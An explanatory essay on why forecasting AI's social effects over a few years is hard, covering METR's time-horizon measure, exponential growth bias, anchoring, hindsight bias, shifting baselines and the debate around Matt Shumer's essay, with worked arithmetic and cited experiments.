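# Forecasting how AI will change society within a few years: why it is hard, and how the recent past shapes the judgement

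## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Forecasting how artificial intelligence (AI) will change society means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people and firms will use them, and how work, politics and daily life will change as a result. When the forecast covers only a few years, the forecaster usually judges the coming change against a reference point, which is either the present or a remembered moment a few years ago. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and has hardly used one since has a different reference point from someone who used the newest model this morning, and the two may disagree about the next three years for that reason alone. The question is whether people who judge this way systematically underrate the pace of change or are just as prone to overrate it.

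### A reference point in March 2025

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The best public models then had a time horizon of about an hour on tasks drawn largely from software work. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

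METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings it falls back on estimates. It then runs an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through a task in many steps, six times on every task. From the results it fits a curve for the probability p that the agent succeeds on a task of length t:

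p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t)))

The numbers a and b differ between AI systems. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, so ln t = a/b.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the people METR times start each task without prior context, as a new hire would.

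The data behind the original measure showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months, as METR (2026) noted when it revised its task set in January 2026. What a reader in March 2025 expected for November 2026, 20 months later, would have depended heavily on how they used that fact.

| Forecast made in March 2025 | Time horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Straight line (the last seven months' gain, half an hour, repeats every seven months) | about 2.4 hours |
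| Doubling every seven months continues | about 7 hours |
| *What METR reported* | *up to 27 hours* |

Growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential, but people tend to extend it as if it were a straight line. Experiments have documented this habit, which is called exponential growth bias. But even a reader without the bias who projected the known trend correctly would have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of nearly four. It rose from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which means it doubled roughly every four months.

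Some of that gap may come from the change of tasks. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed new tasks because it considered any measurement above 16 hours on the older set unreliable. Long tasks are also hard to time. In the January 2026 set, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in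 either direction. Dividing 27 hours by that factor leaves nearly 12, which is still above the trend, so it is more certain that the result beat the trend than by how much.

A more basic difficulty is that equal multiples need not be equal amounts of progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the measure from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. The tenfold rise from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold rise, to five hours. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always stands for the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does. If he is right, it is possible to measure the pace of a particular quantity but not of "AI progress"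 as such, and a forecast has to say which quantity it means.

### Capability, use and social effect

Most forecasts about AI concern capability (what AI systems can do), use (how much people and firms employ them) or social effect (what then changes in work, politics and daily life). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), draws nearly the same distinctions and illustrates them with electricity. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before it made manufacturing as a whole noticeably more productive. An observer in 1900 could have been right about what electric machinery would do but wrong by a generation about when the effect would appear in output. Economists call the process in between diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households.

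Because of the same gap, two AI forecasts that seem opposed can both be correct. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. These predictions are compatible because the researcher is forecasting capability and the economist a social effect. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that past lags will repeat, because firms can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

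AI appears less capable in the workplace than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. METR defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it completes about half the time, so the October figures imply a horizon of roughly a few hours inside OpenAI, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that extending METR's curve badly overstates what AI does in real work, and that the gap is widening.

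Naam has a point about the level, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, whereas METR times people who are new to the work and so need longer. A task that counts as two hours on OpenAI's scale can therefore count as much more on METR's. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster who measures progress by coding will therefore see faster change than one who looks at work that takes human judgement to assess.

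### What it would mean to underrate the pace

People underrate the pace of change when they forecast less of it than occurs. Surprise is weak evidence of this, because people forget what they expected. A proper test compares a forecast recorded in advance with the outcome, and the two together are called a scored forecast. One shortfall could be bad luck, but misses that are mostly in the same direction across many forecasts show a tendency.

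The test also needs two simple baselines to compare people's forecasts with. The no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and trend extrapolation predicts that the recent trend will continue. Comparing people with both distinguishes errors of judgement from unexpected changes in the trend. In the METR case, a reader who expected two hours made an error of judgement by ignoring the visible trend, while a reader who expected seven hours read the trend correctly but was still too low because progress accelerated. Only the first error suggests a bias that a forecaster could correct by doing the arithmetic. Trend extrapolation can also miss a coming slowdown. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a limit, and METR points out that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth.

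Careful forecasters give probabilities rather than a single number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) looked back at a forecast she had recorded on 14 January 2026 for the best time horizon at the end of that year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below it. (The median of a group's answers is the middle one.) She gave a 20% chance to a figure under about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one over about 40. A single outcome can hardly prove such a forecast wrong. Forecasters can be tested over many forecasts, by checking whether events they gave a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

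By 5 March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, thought the January forecast was much too low. A model released in February had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she now guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. At face value, the 27 hours that METR reported in November makes the January median look good and the March revision look like an overestimate by a factor of almost four. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in METR's older set, and she doubted that anyone would be able to measure it, while the November figure comes from harder tasks. Still, the episode suggests that forecasts can be too high as well as too low.

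A superforecaster is a person with a documented record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters usually qualify by placing in the top 2% of a four-year forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, or by being highly accurate on a later public platform. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 10 superforecasters and eight specialists in AI forecasting. The specialists gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would roughly triple in speed before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups had to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their answers were much closer, at 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters.

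The specialists and superforecasters did not converge at all on AI's social effects. The survey asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and the gap remained when they assumed that AI progress tripled. With 18 participants this is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between capability and social effect. The two groups could name evidence that would settle most of their disagreement about capabilities, but little that would settle their disagreement about social effects. The superforecasters' good record does not settle the matter in their favor, because they earned it on shorter-term and more ordinary questions.

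### Two rival claims

One claim is that people are too slow to expect change. They start from the world they know and adjust too little, an error psychologists call anchoring. When growth is exponential, a small adjustment leaves them further behind each year. Cotra's title admits a similar mistake. Sarma and colleagues add that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved to earlier dates for human-level AI. This is weaker support than it seems, because the revisions show that people changed their minds, but we can't know that the old dates were too late until human-level AI arrives.

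The opposite claim is that people in every age believe theirs is changing uniquely fast. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued this around the end of the 2010s in *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating—Because You've Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*. The historian Henry Adams, looking at a dynamo in Paris in 1900, felt his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new." In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler called the change around him bigger than the industrial revolution. ITIF answers such impressions with figures from earlier decades. The share of American households with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% ten years later, and registered motor vehicles from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. ITIF thinks people hold this belief because claims of novelty win attention, and because people notice the few things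 that change quickly, such as their phones, and overlook the many that barely change.

ITIF wrote before current AI systems existed, and says openly that it wants to weaken anti-technology feeling. Its numbers also measure use and social effect, so they can't settle a claim about capability. The larger point still holds. Adams and Toffler may have been wrong to think their own times unique, but that doesn't show whether they would have correctly guessed the number of cars in 1926 or computers in 1990. Judging whether an age is unique means comparing it with the past, while judging a forecast means comparing it with the outcome. The same person can exaggerate how exceptional the age is and still underestimate next year's models, or underestimate the machines and overestimate their effect on society.

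Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and none is sufficient alone. Laboratory experiments can isolate what causes an error because the researcher controls both the starting number and the right answer, but a volunteer extending a curve for small stakes is in a different position from a minister planning for 2029. Studies that compare people's memories with the records can show whether their reference point is wrong, though misjudging the past does not prove that a person will misjudge the future. Old technology forecasts can be checked against what happened, but many were vague, and the ones people kept are the famous successes and failures. Scored forecasts about AI test the question most directly, but they cover a short and unusually fast period and mostly concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Surveys record what large numbers of people expect now, but their answers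 shift with the wording and can't be checked until the years in question have passed.

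## How a reference point from a few years ago shapes a forecast

On one common account, people forecast society three years ahead by picking a starting state, usually the present as they know it, recalling how much has changed since a reference point a few years back, and projecting a similar amount of change forward. Someone who remembers the chatbots of late 2023 as clumsy and finds today's much better will expect those of late 2029 to be much better again.

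Forecasters may have an outdated picture of current AI, and may remember the change since their reference point as smaller or larger than it was. Even someone with current knowledge and a perfect memory can extrapolate badly from that change, and simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be.

### Projecting the same distance forward

Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months and is 1 today. Three years ago it was 1/8, so it has gained 0.875. A person who expects the same gain over the next three years will forecast 1.875, but the quantity will reach 8.

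In general, let d be the doubling time and w the length of time the person looks back and then forward. The quantity grows by a factor r = 2^(w/d) in each such period. As multiples of today's level,

straight-line forecast = 2 − 1/r

true level = r

A doubling time of seven months, which METR's original data showed for time horizons, makes r about 35 over three years. The straight-line forecast is then 1.97 and the true level 35, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 18, compared with a little over four for a 12-month doubling time. The forecast hardly changes with faster growth because it adds the past gain to the present level, and a quantity that started above zero must have gained less than its present level. This method therefore never forecasts as much as a doubling, however fast the growth or long the period.

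Projecting the ratio instead of the gain corrects this. If growth stays exponential, a quantity that is eight times its level of three years ago will be eight times today's level in three years, and the same method works for any period. But this correct method is much more sensitive to errors of memory than adding gains. A person who remembers the old level as a quarter of today's, when it was an eighth, will forecast four times today's level instead of eight. If a person who adds gains makes the same error, the forecast only drops from 1.875 to 1.75 times today's level.

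On an S-curve the straight-line method can be too low, exactly right or too high. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

x(t) = L / (1 + exp(−kt))

where L is the limit, k sets the speed and t is the time since the midpoint, at which the quantity has reached half its limit. The curve is symmetric, so that x(t) + x(−t) = L. At the midpoint, the gain over the last w years is L/2 − x(−w), and the gain over the next w years is x(w) − L/2. Because of the symmetry these are equal, and adding the past gain to the present level gives exactly the right answer. The table uses a curve with a limit of 100 that doubles about every 12 months in its early phase.

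| Where the forecaster stands | Level three years ago | Level today | Straight-line forecast for three years ahead | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the midpoint | 1.5 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 50.0 |
| At the midpoint | 11.1 | 50.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Three years after the midpoint | 50.0 | 88.9 | 127.8 | 98.5 |

Projecting the ratio does worse here. A forecaster three years before the midpoint gets about 80 instead of 50, and one at the midpoint gets 225, which is more than twice the limit.

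Adoption of a technology always has a limit of this kind, because no more than 100% of households can own it. According to ITIF, the share of American households with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% in 1935. A forecast that added the same gain for the next ten years would have put ownership at 126% in 1945. It is much harder to say where the limit of AI capability lies, or whether it is near enough to matter by 2029.

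### Out-of-date starting points and anchors

All of this assumes that people know what AI can do today. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, thinks most of them don't. In *Something big is happening in AI* (February 2026), he wrote that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found it unimpressive were right at the time, but that many still judge AI by that experience. He added that most people use free versions, which he put at more than a year behind the paid ones. John Coogan of the technology show TBPN disagreed with parts of the essay but accepted this point. His *AI Is Not Covid* lists images of six-fingered hands and invented facts among the reference points that people still use although they are "woefully out of date."

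If a quantity doubles every 12 months, a person whose picture of the present is two years old starts from a quarter of the true level. If they forecast three years ahead by adding the gain from the three years before that point, their forecast is about 0.47 times today's level.

First impressions may also last because people remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) suggest that a person's first and most recent encounters with AI may therefore have too much influence on how they judge its course. They proposed a test of this idea but did not carry it out.

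Anchoring can distort a forecast even when the starting point is current. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

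In another experiment, the anchor came from the subjects' own arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median guess was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low guesses to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upward too little. The ascending product resembles fast growth because the early steps are small and most of the increase comes at the end.

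Anchoring on the present should make people expect too little change, but anchoring can also make them expect too much. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red than on drawing one from a bag that is half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust down too little, and Tversky and Kahneman infer that people overrate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed. A large social effect from AI by 2029 also depends on several steps. AI systems have to be able to do the work, firms have to buy and trust them, regulators have to allow it, and workplaces have to reorganise. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only 41%. Anchoring could therefore lead people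 to underestimate how much AI's capabilities will improve and overestimate its effect on society.

Someone else's forecast can be an anchor too. Shumer cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Readers who see that number before forming their own view may settle on too high an estimate, even after discounting it.

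Moving only part of the way from a starting point is not always a mistake. Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, model a person who has time to consider only one piece of evidence, and arrive at

estimate = anchor + f × (evidence − anchor)

f = [1/(1 + K)] × γ²/(γ² + σ²)

K is the odds the person gives, after seeing the evidence, that the anchor is exactly right. γ is how far from the anchor they think the truth could lie if the anchor is wrong, and σ is the typical error in the evidence. The fraction f is always below one, and it shrinks as the evidence gets less reliable. So it is sensible for a person to move only a little after one excited report about AI, but a mistake to move no further after the twentieth good report. In the model's simulations, further evidence soon removes the bias if people shift their anchor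 to where the evidence points, but the bias persists if they shift it only to their latest cautious estimate. Fumarola and colleagues built the model for choices between gambles, so applying it to forecasting is an analogy.

### Why the distance travelled may look too short

How much change a person recalls depends on how surprising the present would have been to their earlier self, and people are bad at judging that. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as a campaign the British fought against the Gurkhas of Nepal from 1814. Some students did not learn how the event ended. Others read, often falsely, that one of four possible outcomes had happened. All of them then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know the ending gave a British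 victory an average probability of 34%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap narrowed only to 9.2 points, so people could not set aside what they had learned. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, people had estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. In the same way, someone who thought in 2022 that AI was unlikely to write whole programs soon may now remember more or less expecting it, and the years since will seem less surprising than they were. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate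 past surprises see little reason to change how they make predictions.

The evidence is less solid than the experiment's fame suggests. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's record of repeated studies, lists three replications. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias with 890 participants, at a moderately large 0.6 standard deviations, but smaller projects in 2024 and 2025 did not find it. There is even less evidence that a distorted memory leads to a distorted forecast. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) mentions as an extreme possibility "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future." Silverstein's doctoral dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025), notes that researchers had long supposed that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, but that he knew of no empirical evidence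 for it.

People who get used to improvements could underestimate how much has changed, even if they remember the facts correctly. In *Why We Likely Underappreciate the Pace of Technological Progress*, Guzey observes that Gmail's autocomplete writes half of his emails, and that he is mostly disappointed at having to write the other half. Antibiotics probably saved his life twice in childhood, and he almost never thinks about it. He supposes that people have a roughly constant number of worries at any time. When they look back ten years, they remember having as many worries as they have now, and conclude that little has improved. They would conclude this whatever the true pace of progress, so the feeling is not evidence about the pace. Guzey is 70% confident in the general argument, and his evidence is introspection. He is also writing mainly about whether progress makes people feel better,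 not how much they think has changed.

His essay includes a mock guide for sceptics of technological progress. It tells them to dismiss a new invention because it isn't in wide use yet, and a widely used technology because people were already talking about it 30 years ago. This works in any decade because the sceptic switches between capability and use. People can mislead themselves in the same way if they shift their reference point without noticing.

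Ecologists call a similar process shifting baseline syndrome. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so a long decline looks small to each of them. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed older people with the higher baseline. The count does not reflect the size or statistical significance of the differences, and about 80% of the measures concerned fishers, farmers and others who work in primary industries. With a technology that improves, newcomers would have the higher baseline, so a student who first used a chatbot in 2025 would have little progress to remember.

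A person's baseline can also shift within a few years. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that people judge whether weather is normal by the last few years, not by longer history. According to *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* (2025), people stop finding unusual temperatures remarkable after about five years, but their negative feelings about extreme temperatures did not fall over the same period. If AI works the same way, daily users may soon forget how much their tools have improved, while people who tried a chatbot once and gave up may never notice the improvement.

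### Editing the present

When people imagine a future year, they often copy the present and change only the thing they are thinking about. Vanderbilt's Nautilus article *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (2015) describes a 1960s film about the office of the future that anticipated devices such as the fax machine but showed no women in the office. Pictures of self-driving cars from the 1950s showed families playing board games, but Vanderbilt suspects that real passengers would work.

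This habit produces errors in both directions. The film predicted machines well but missed one of the largest social changes of the century, while many other forecasts of the period had commuters in flying cars. A forecast can also be wrong about the kind of change as well as the amount. The washing machine freed women from hours of labor and might have upset the division of work between the sexes, but the psychologists Nina Hansen and Tom Postmes, whom Vanderbilt cites, argue that it at first reinforced that division. Middle-class women took over the jobs their servants had done, and the role of the housewife emerged. Someone who had correctly predicted how well the machine would work and how many homes would buy one could still have missed this effect.

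### The looking-back argument

To counter these errors, some writers on AI imagine describing today to someone in 2019 or 2022. They could use Shumer's account of an ordinary Monday in February 2026, when he asked an AI in plain English for an app and left his computer for four hours. By the time he returned, the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, clicked through the app to test it and fixed what it found unsatisfactory. A listener in 2019 would have wrongly dismissed this as absurd. So sounding absurd today is a poor reason to reject a description of 2029. If the pace of change doesn't slow, 2029 should include things that sound as absurd now as that Monday would have in 2019.

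The argument has a modest conclusion, that absurdity is weak evidence, and an ambitious one, that great change is coming. The modest conclusion can be put as a formula. Let a be the share of true descriptions of the future that sound absurd and b the share of false ones that do. On hearing an absurd description, a person should then update as follows:

odds after = odds before × a/b

Looking back shows that a large share of predictions that come true sound absurd beforehand. It does not show what share of false predictions sound absurd, but that share must also be high, given how many absurd predictions came to nothing. If 60% of true predictions and 90% of false ones sound absurd, a prediction that started with a 10% chance should fall to about 7% if it sounds absurd. It would be wrong to dismiss it, but looking back has not made it more likely. Concluding that it is more likely requires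 evidence about the pace of change.

Shumer compares AI to the pandemic. In February 2020, he writes, anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on strange corners of the internet, and about three weeks later the world had changed. The longer original of his essay recalls a life "you wouldn't have believed if you'd described it to yourself a month earlier." He thinks AI is now at the stage where warnings still seem overblown, and that it will be much bigger than Covid. The example is effective because almost every reader remembers being surprised, but it leaves out the warnings that also seemed overblown and turned out to be wrong, which few people remember.

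The ambitious version of the argument depends on an accurate memory. Whoever imagines the person from 2019 already knows what happened, and hindsight bias would make that imagined person too hard to surprise. The choice of what to describe has the opposite effect, because anyone who makes the argument picks the most startling things about the present and leaves out the commute, the supermarket and the school run, which someone from 2019 would recognise at once. Vanderbilt describes a time capsule from 1927 that was opened in 1999, during halftime at a University of Washington basketball game. It held old newspapers, a dime, a student handbook and a building permit, and the crowd booed. Written forecasts from 2019 or 2022 avoid both problems.

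Such a forecast also depends on a steady rate of change. Coogan objects to comparing AI with the pandemic on mathematical grounds, because Covid infections followed a logistic curve as the virus ran out of people to infect. He thinks AI has more room to grow, since less than 1% of humanity's energy goes to it, but he expects the change in ordinary life to feel like a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. Shumer writes that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. One partial check on this rule is that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, but only to 46%.

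Finally, social effects have to follow capability after a predictable delay, and Shumer's critics object most strongly to this assumption. Pavón writes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the pandemic was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions," whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and the inertia of organisations. Coogan makes the same point using people he knows, such as a surgeon who might get a better price on booking software but whose patients will still want the surgeon to operate. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrows Shumer's title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI now completes long and complex tasks at record speed. But they object that he treats its consequences as something that will happen to people, when people can decide what to do with it. Both are affiliated with the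 Abundance Institute and want faster adoption and fewer restrictions, so they disagree with Shumer more about fear than about pace.

Shumer and Pavón disagree less than their tone suggests. Shumer says that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and that regulated industries and licensed professions will change later. Pavón's contrast overlooks that, although the virus spread without anyone's permission in 2020, governments, firms and schools decided to close offices and send children home. Institutions can evidently act within weeks when they see a pressing reason. The main dispute is whether AI will give them such a reason by 2029 or leave each firm free to wait for its next budget, and the memory of February 2020 can't settle that.

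### Two, five or twenty years back

The choice of reference point can determine the conclusion. *Decoding climate anomalies* (2026) gives an example from weather records. The European heatwave of August 2003 looks extreme compared with a 30-year average, but most decision-makers would not think the same temperatures extreme compared with the average of 2018 to 2022, which were hot and dry years.

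Suppose again that a quantity doubles every 12 months, and a person wants to forecast its value three years from now. They work out the average yearly gain since their reference point and add three times that gain to the current value.

| Reference point | Forecast for three years ahead (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Two years ago | 2.1 |
| Five years ago | 1.6 |
| Twenty years ago | 1.15 |
| *True level* | *8* |

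Looking further back makes this forecast worse, because the average then includes early years when the quantity was tiny and gained almost nothing. A person who projects ratios would get 8 from any of these reference points, but only because the growth in the example is steady.

METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since March 2025, compared with about every seven months before that. If the recent pace held for three more years, they would grow about 380-fold, to some 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. A person who looks back five years would also count the slower period. If the seven-month rate held from late 2021 until March 2025, the average doubling time over the five years is a little under six months, and the same three-year projection gives about 80-fold growth, to around 2,100 hours, or one year of full-time work. The two projections differ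 by a factor of nearly five only because they use different reference points. Neither is a sound forecast, because the measurements are so uncertain and people know so little about tasks of that length. Forecasters who use a recent reference point will detect an acceleration sooner than those who use a distant one, but they are also more likely to mistake a short burst for a trend.

People also disagree about what longer periods of history imply. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the AI blog Second Thoughts, reviews the history of computing in 25-year steps. In 1950 computers could not play a decent game of checkers. By 1975 experimental programs could handle some areas of medical diagnosis, though nobody used them in practice. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2025 AI could converse on any subject. The post concludes that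 the next 50 years will probably bring changes as large as any in human history, but calls predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic. It also cites a graph of world economic output over two thousand years, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A reader replied that since 1950 the same data look like plain exponential growth, with no sign of a coming break.

For many people, the reference point is their whole life. An American who was 50 in 1945 had lived through two world wars, the fall of several empires, and the spread of the car and the radio. An American who is 50 today has seen the Soviet Union collapse and the internet arrive, but has lived under much the same institutions throughout. The American of 1945 might well have found a forecast of upheaval easier to believe, whatever its merits.

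### The reply that novelty misleads

The historian David Edgerton describes the opposite error in *The Shock of the Old*, which Vanderbilt draws on heavily. Edgerton argues that people notice inventions and overlook the things they actually use. Coal was a bigger source of power at the start of the 21st century than in 1900, and the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V2 rocket did. In 2015 Amazon was experimenting with drone delivery while its same-day parcels crossed New York by bicycle. Vanderbilt adds that he took the subway to a café to write his article and sent it electronically to an editor far away. He could have done the same in the 1920s, less efficiently, with the same subway, a coffee shop and a telegram. ITIF similarly criticizes people who judge the pace of change by their phones.

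Vanderbilt concludes that people expect too much change "because we imagine our lives have changed more than they actually have." His argument has the same three steps as the argument that people expect too little, and differs only in the direction of the memory error. Hindsight bias and habituation would make people underestimate how much has changed, while attention to novelty would make them overestimate it.

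Edgerton's examples are strong evidence that the use of old technologies persists and even grows alongside new ones, so a forecast that everything will be replaced at once will be wrong. The examples do not show that the new technologies improved more slowly than people expected. Computer prices and speeds, for instance, could have improved faster than anyone forecast while people kept riding bicycles. People did expect too much of Vanderbilt's flying cars and moving walkways, but he chose those cases to illustrate a thesis, much as Shumer chose the pandemic.

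The arithmetic helps to show where each error would dominate. Suppose a person remembers the past gain as m times its true size and adds it to the present level. For a quantity that grows by a factor r over the period, the forecast becomes

1 + m(1 − 1/r)

Suppose a person expects the next three years to bring as much change as they remember from the last three. If a quantity doubles every 12 months, they will overestimate it only if they remember the last three years' progress as more than eight times what it was, so exaggerated memories are very unlikely to make them overestimate something like METR's time horizon. For a quantity at the midpoint of an S-curve, or one that changes by a similar amount each year, any exaggeration produces an overestimate. Many features of work and daily life change at a fairly even pace, so exaggeration caused by attention to novelty is a more serious danger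 for forecasts of social effects. Comparing people's memories with old surveys can show whether they remember more or less social change than there was.

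## Experiments on judging growth and judging AI

A forecaster who adds the past gain to the present level will badly underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) tested whether people forecast this way in a classic experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth*. They showed people a pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974, with values of about 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that.

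Half of 22,000 is still 74 times the 1974 value, so some of these people may have expected the index to rise a great deal and still missed how much. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, put the error into a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

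where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. Someone who judged the growth correctly would have a value of 1 for both. For a quantity that doubles every year, a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 mean expecting growth of about 15% a year, and so 1.5 times today's level after three years instead of 8 times. That is lower even than the straight-line forecast, which comes to almost 2. Showing people a longer stretch of the series did not help them.

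The economists Levy and Tasoff describe the error differently, as a mixture of the correct curve and a straight line. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out their formula for a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at rate g for t periods:

expected level = a(1 + g)^t + (1 − a)(1 + gt)

A person with a = 1 judges growth correctly. A person with a = 0 thinks each year adds only what the first year added, and so expects three years of doubling to turn 1 into 4 instead of 8. Both formulas predict people's answers, but they may not describe how people think. Under either formula, people will be surprised repeatedly in the same direction, because after each surprise they apply the same mistaken growth to the new, higher level. For example, borrowers who underestimate how fast their debts grow have to keep cutting their spending plans.

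The difficulty is specific to compounding growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and the participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with almost no bias. People are good at straight-line forecasts, which are usually the kind they need, but they also use them for compounding growth, where they fail.

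### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases were growing fast. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%.

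These participants were recalling published figures and did not have to predict anything. They overestimated the earlier figure and underestimated the present one, and both errors made the change look smaller. The equivalent for AI would be to remember the chatbots of 2023 as better than they were and to think today's systems are worse than they are.

Conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, though their study can't show that the remarks caused the difference. A pure failure of arithmetic would not explain why people with different politics judged the growth over the same five days differently.

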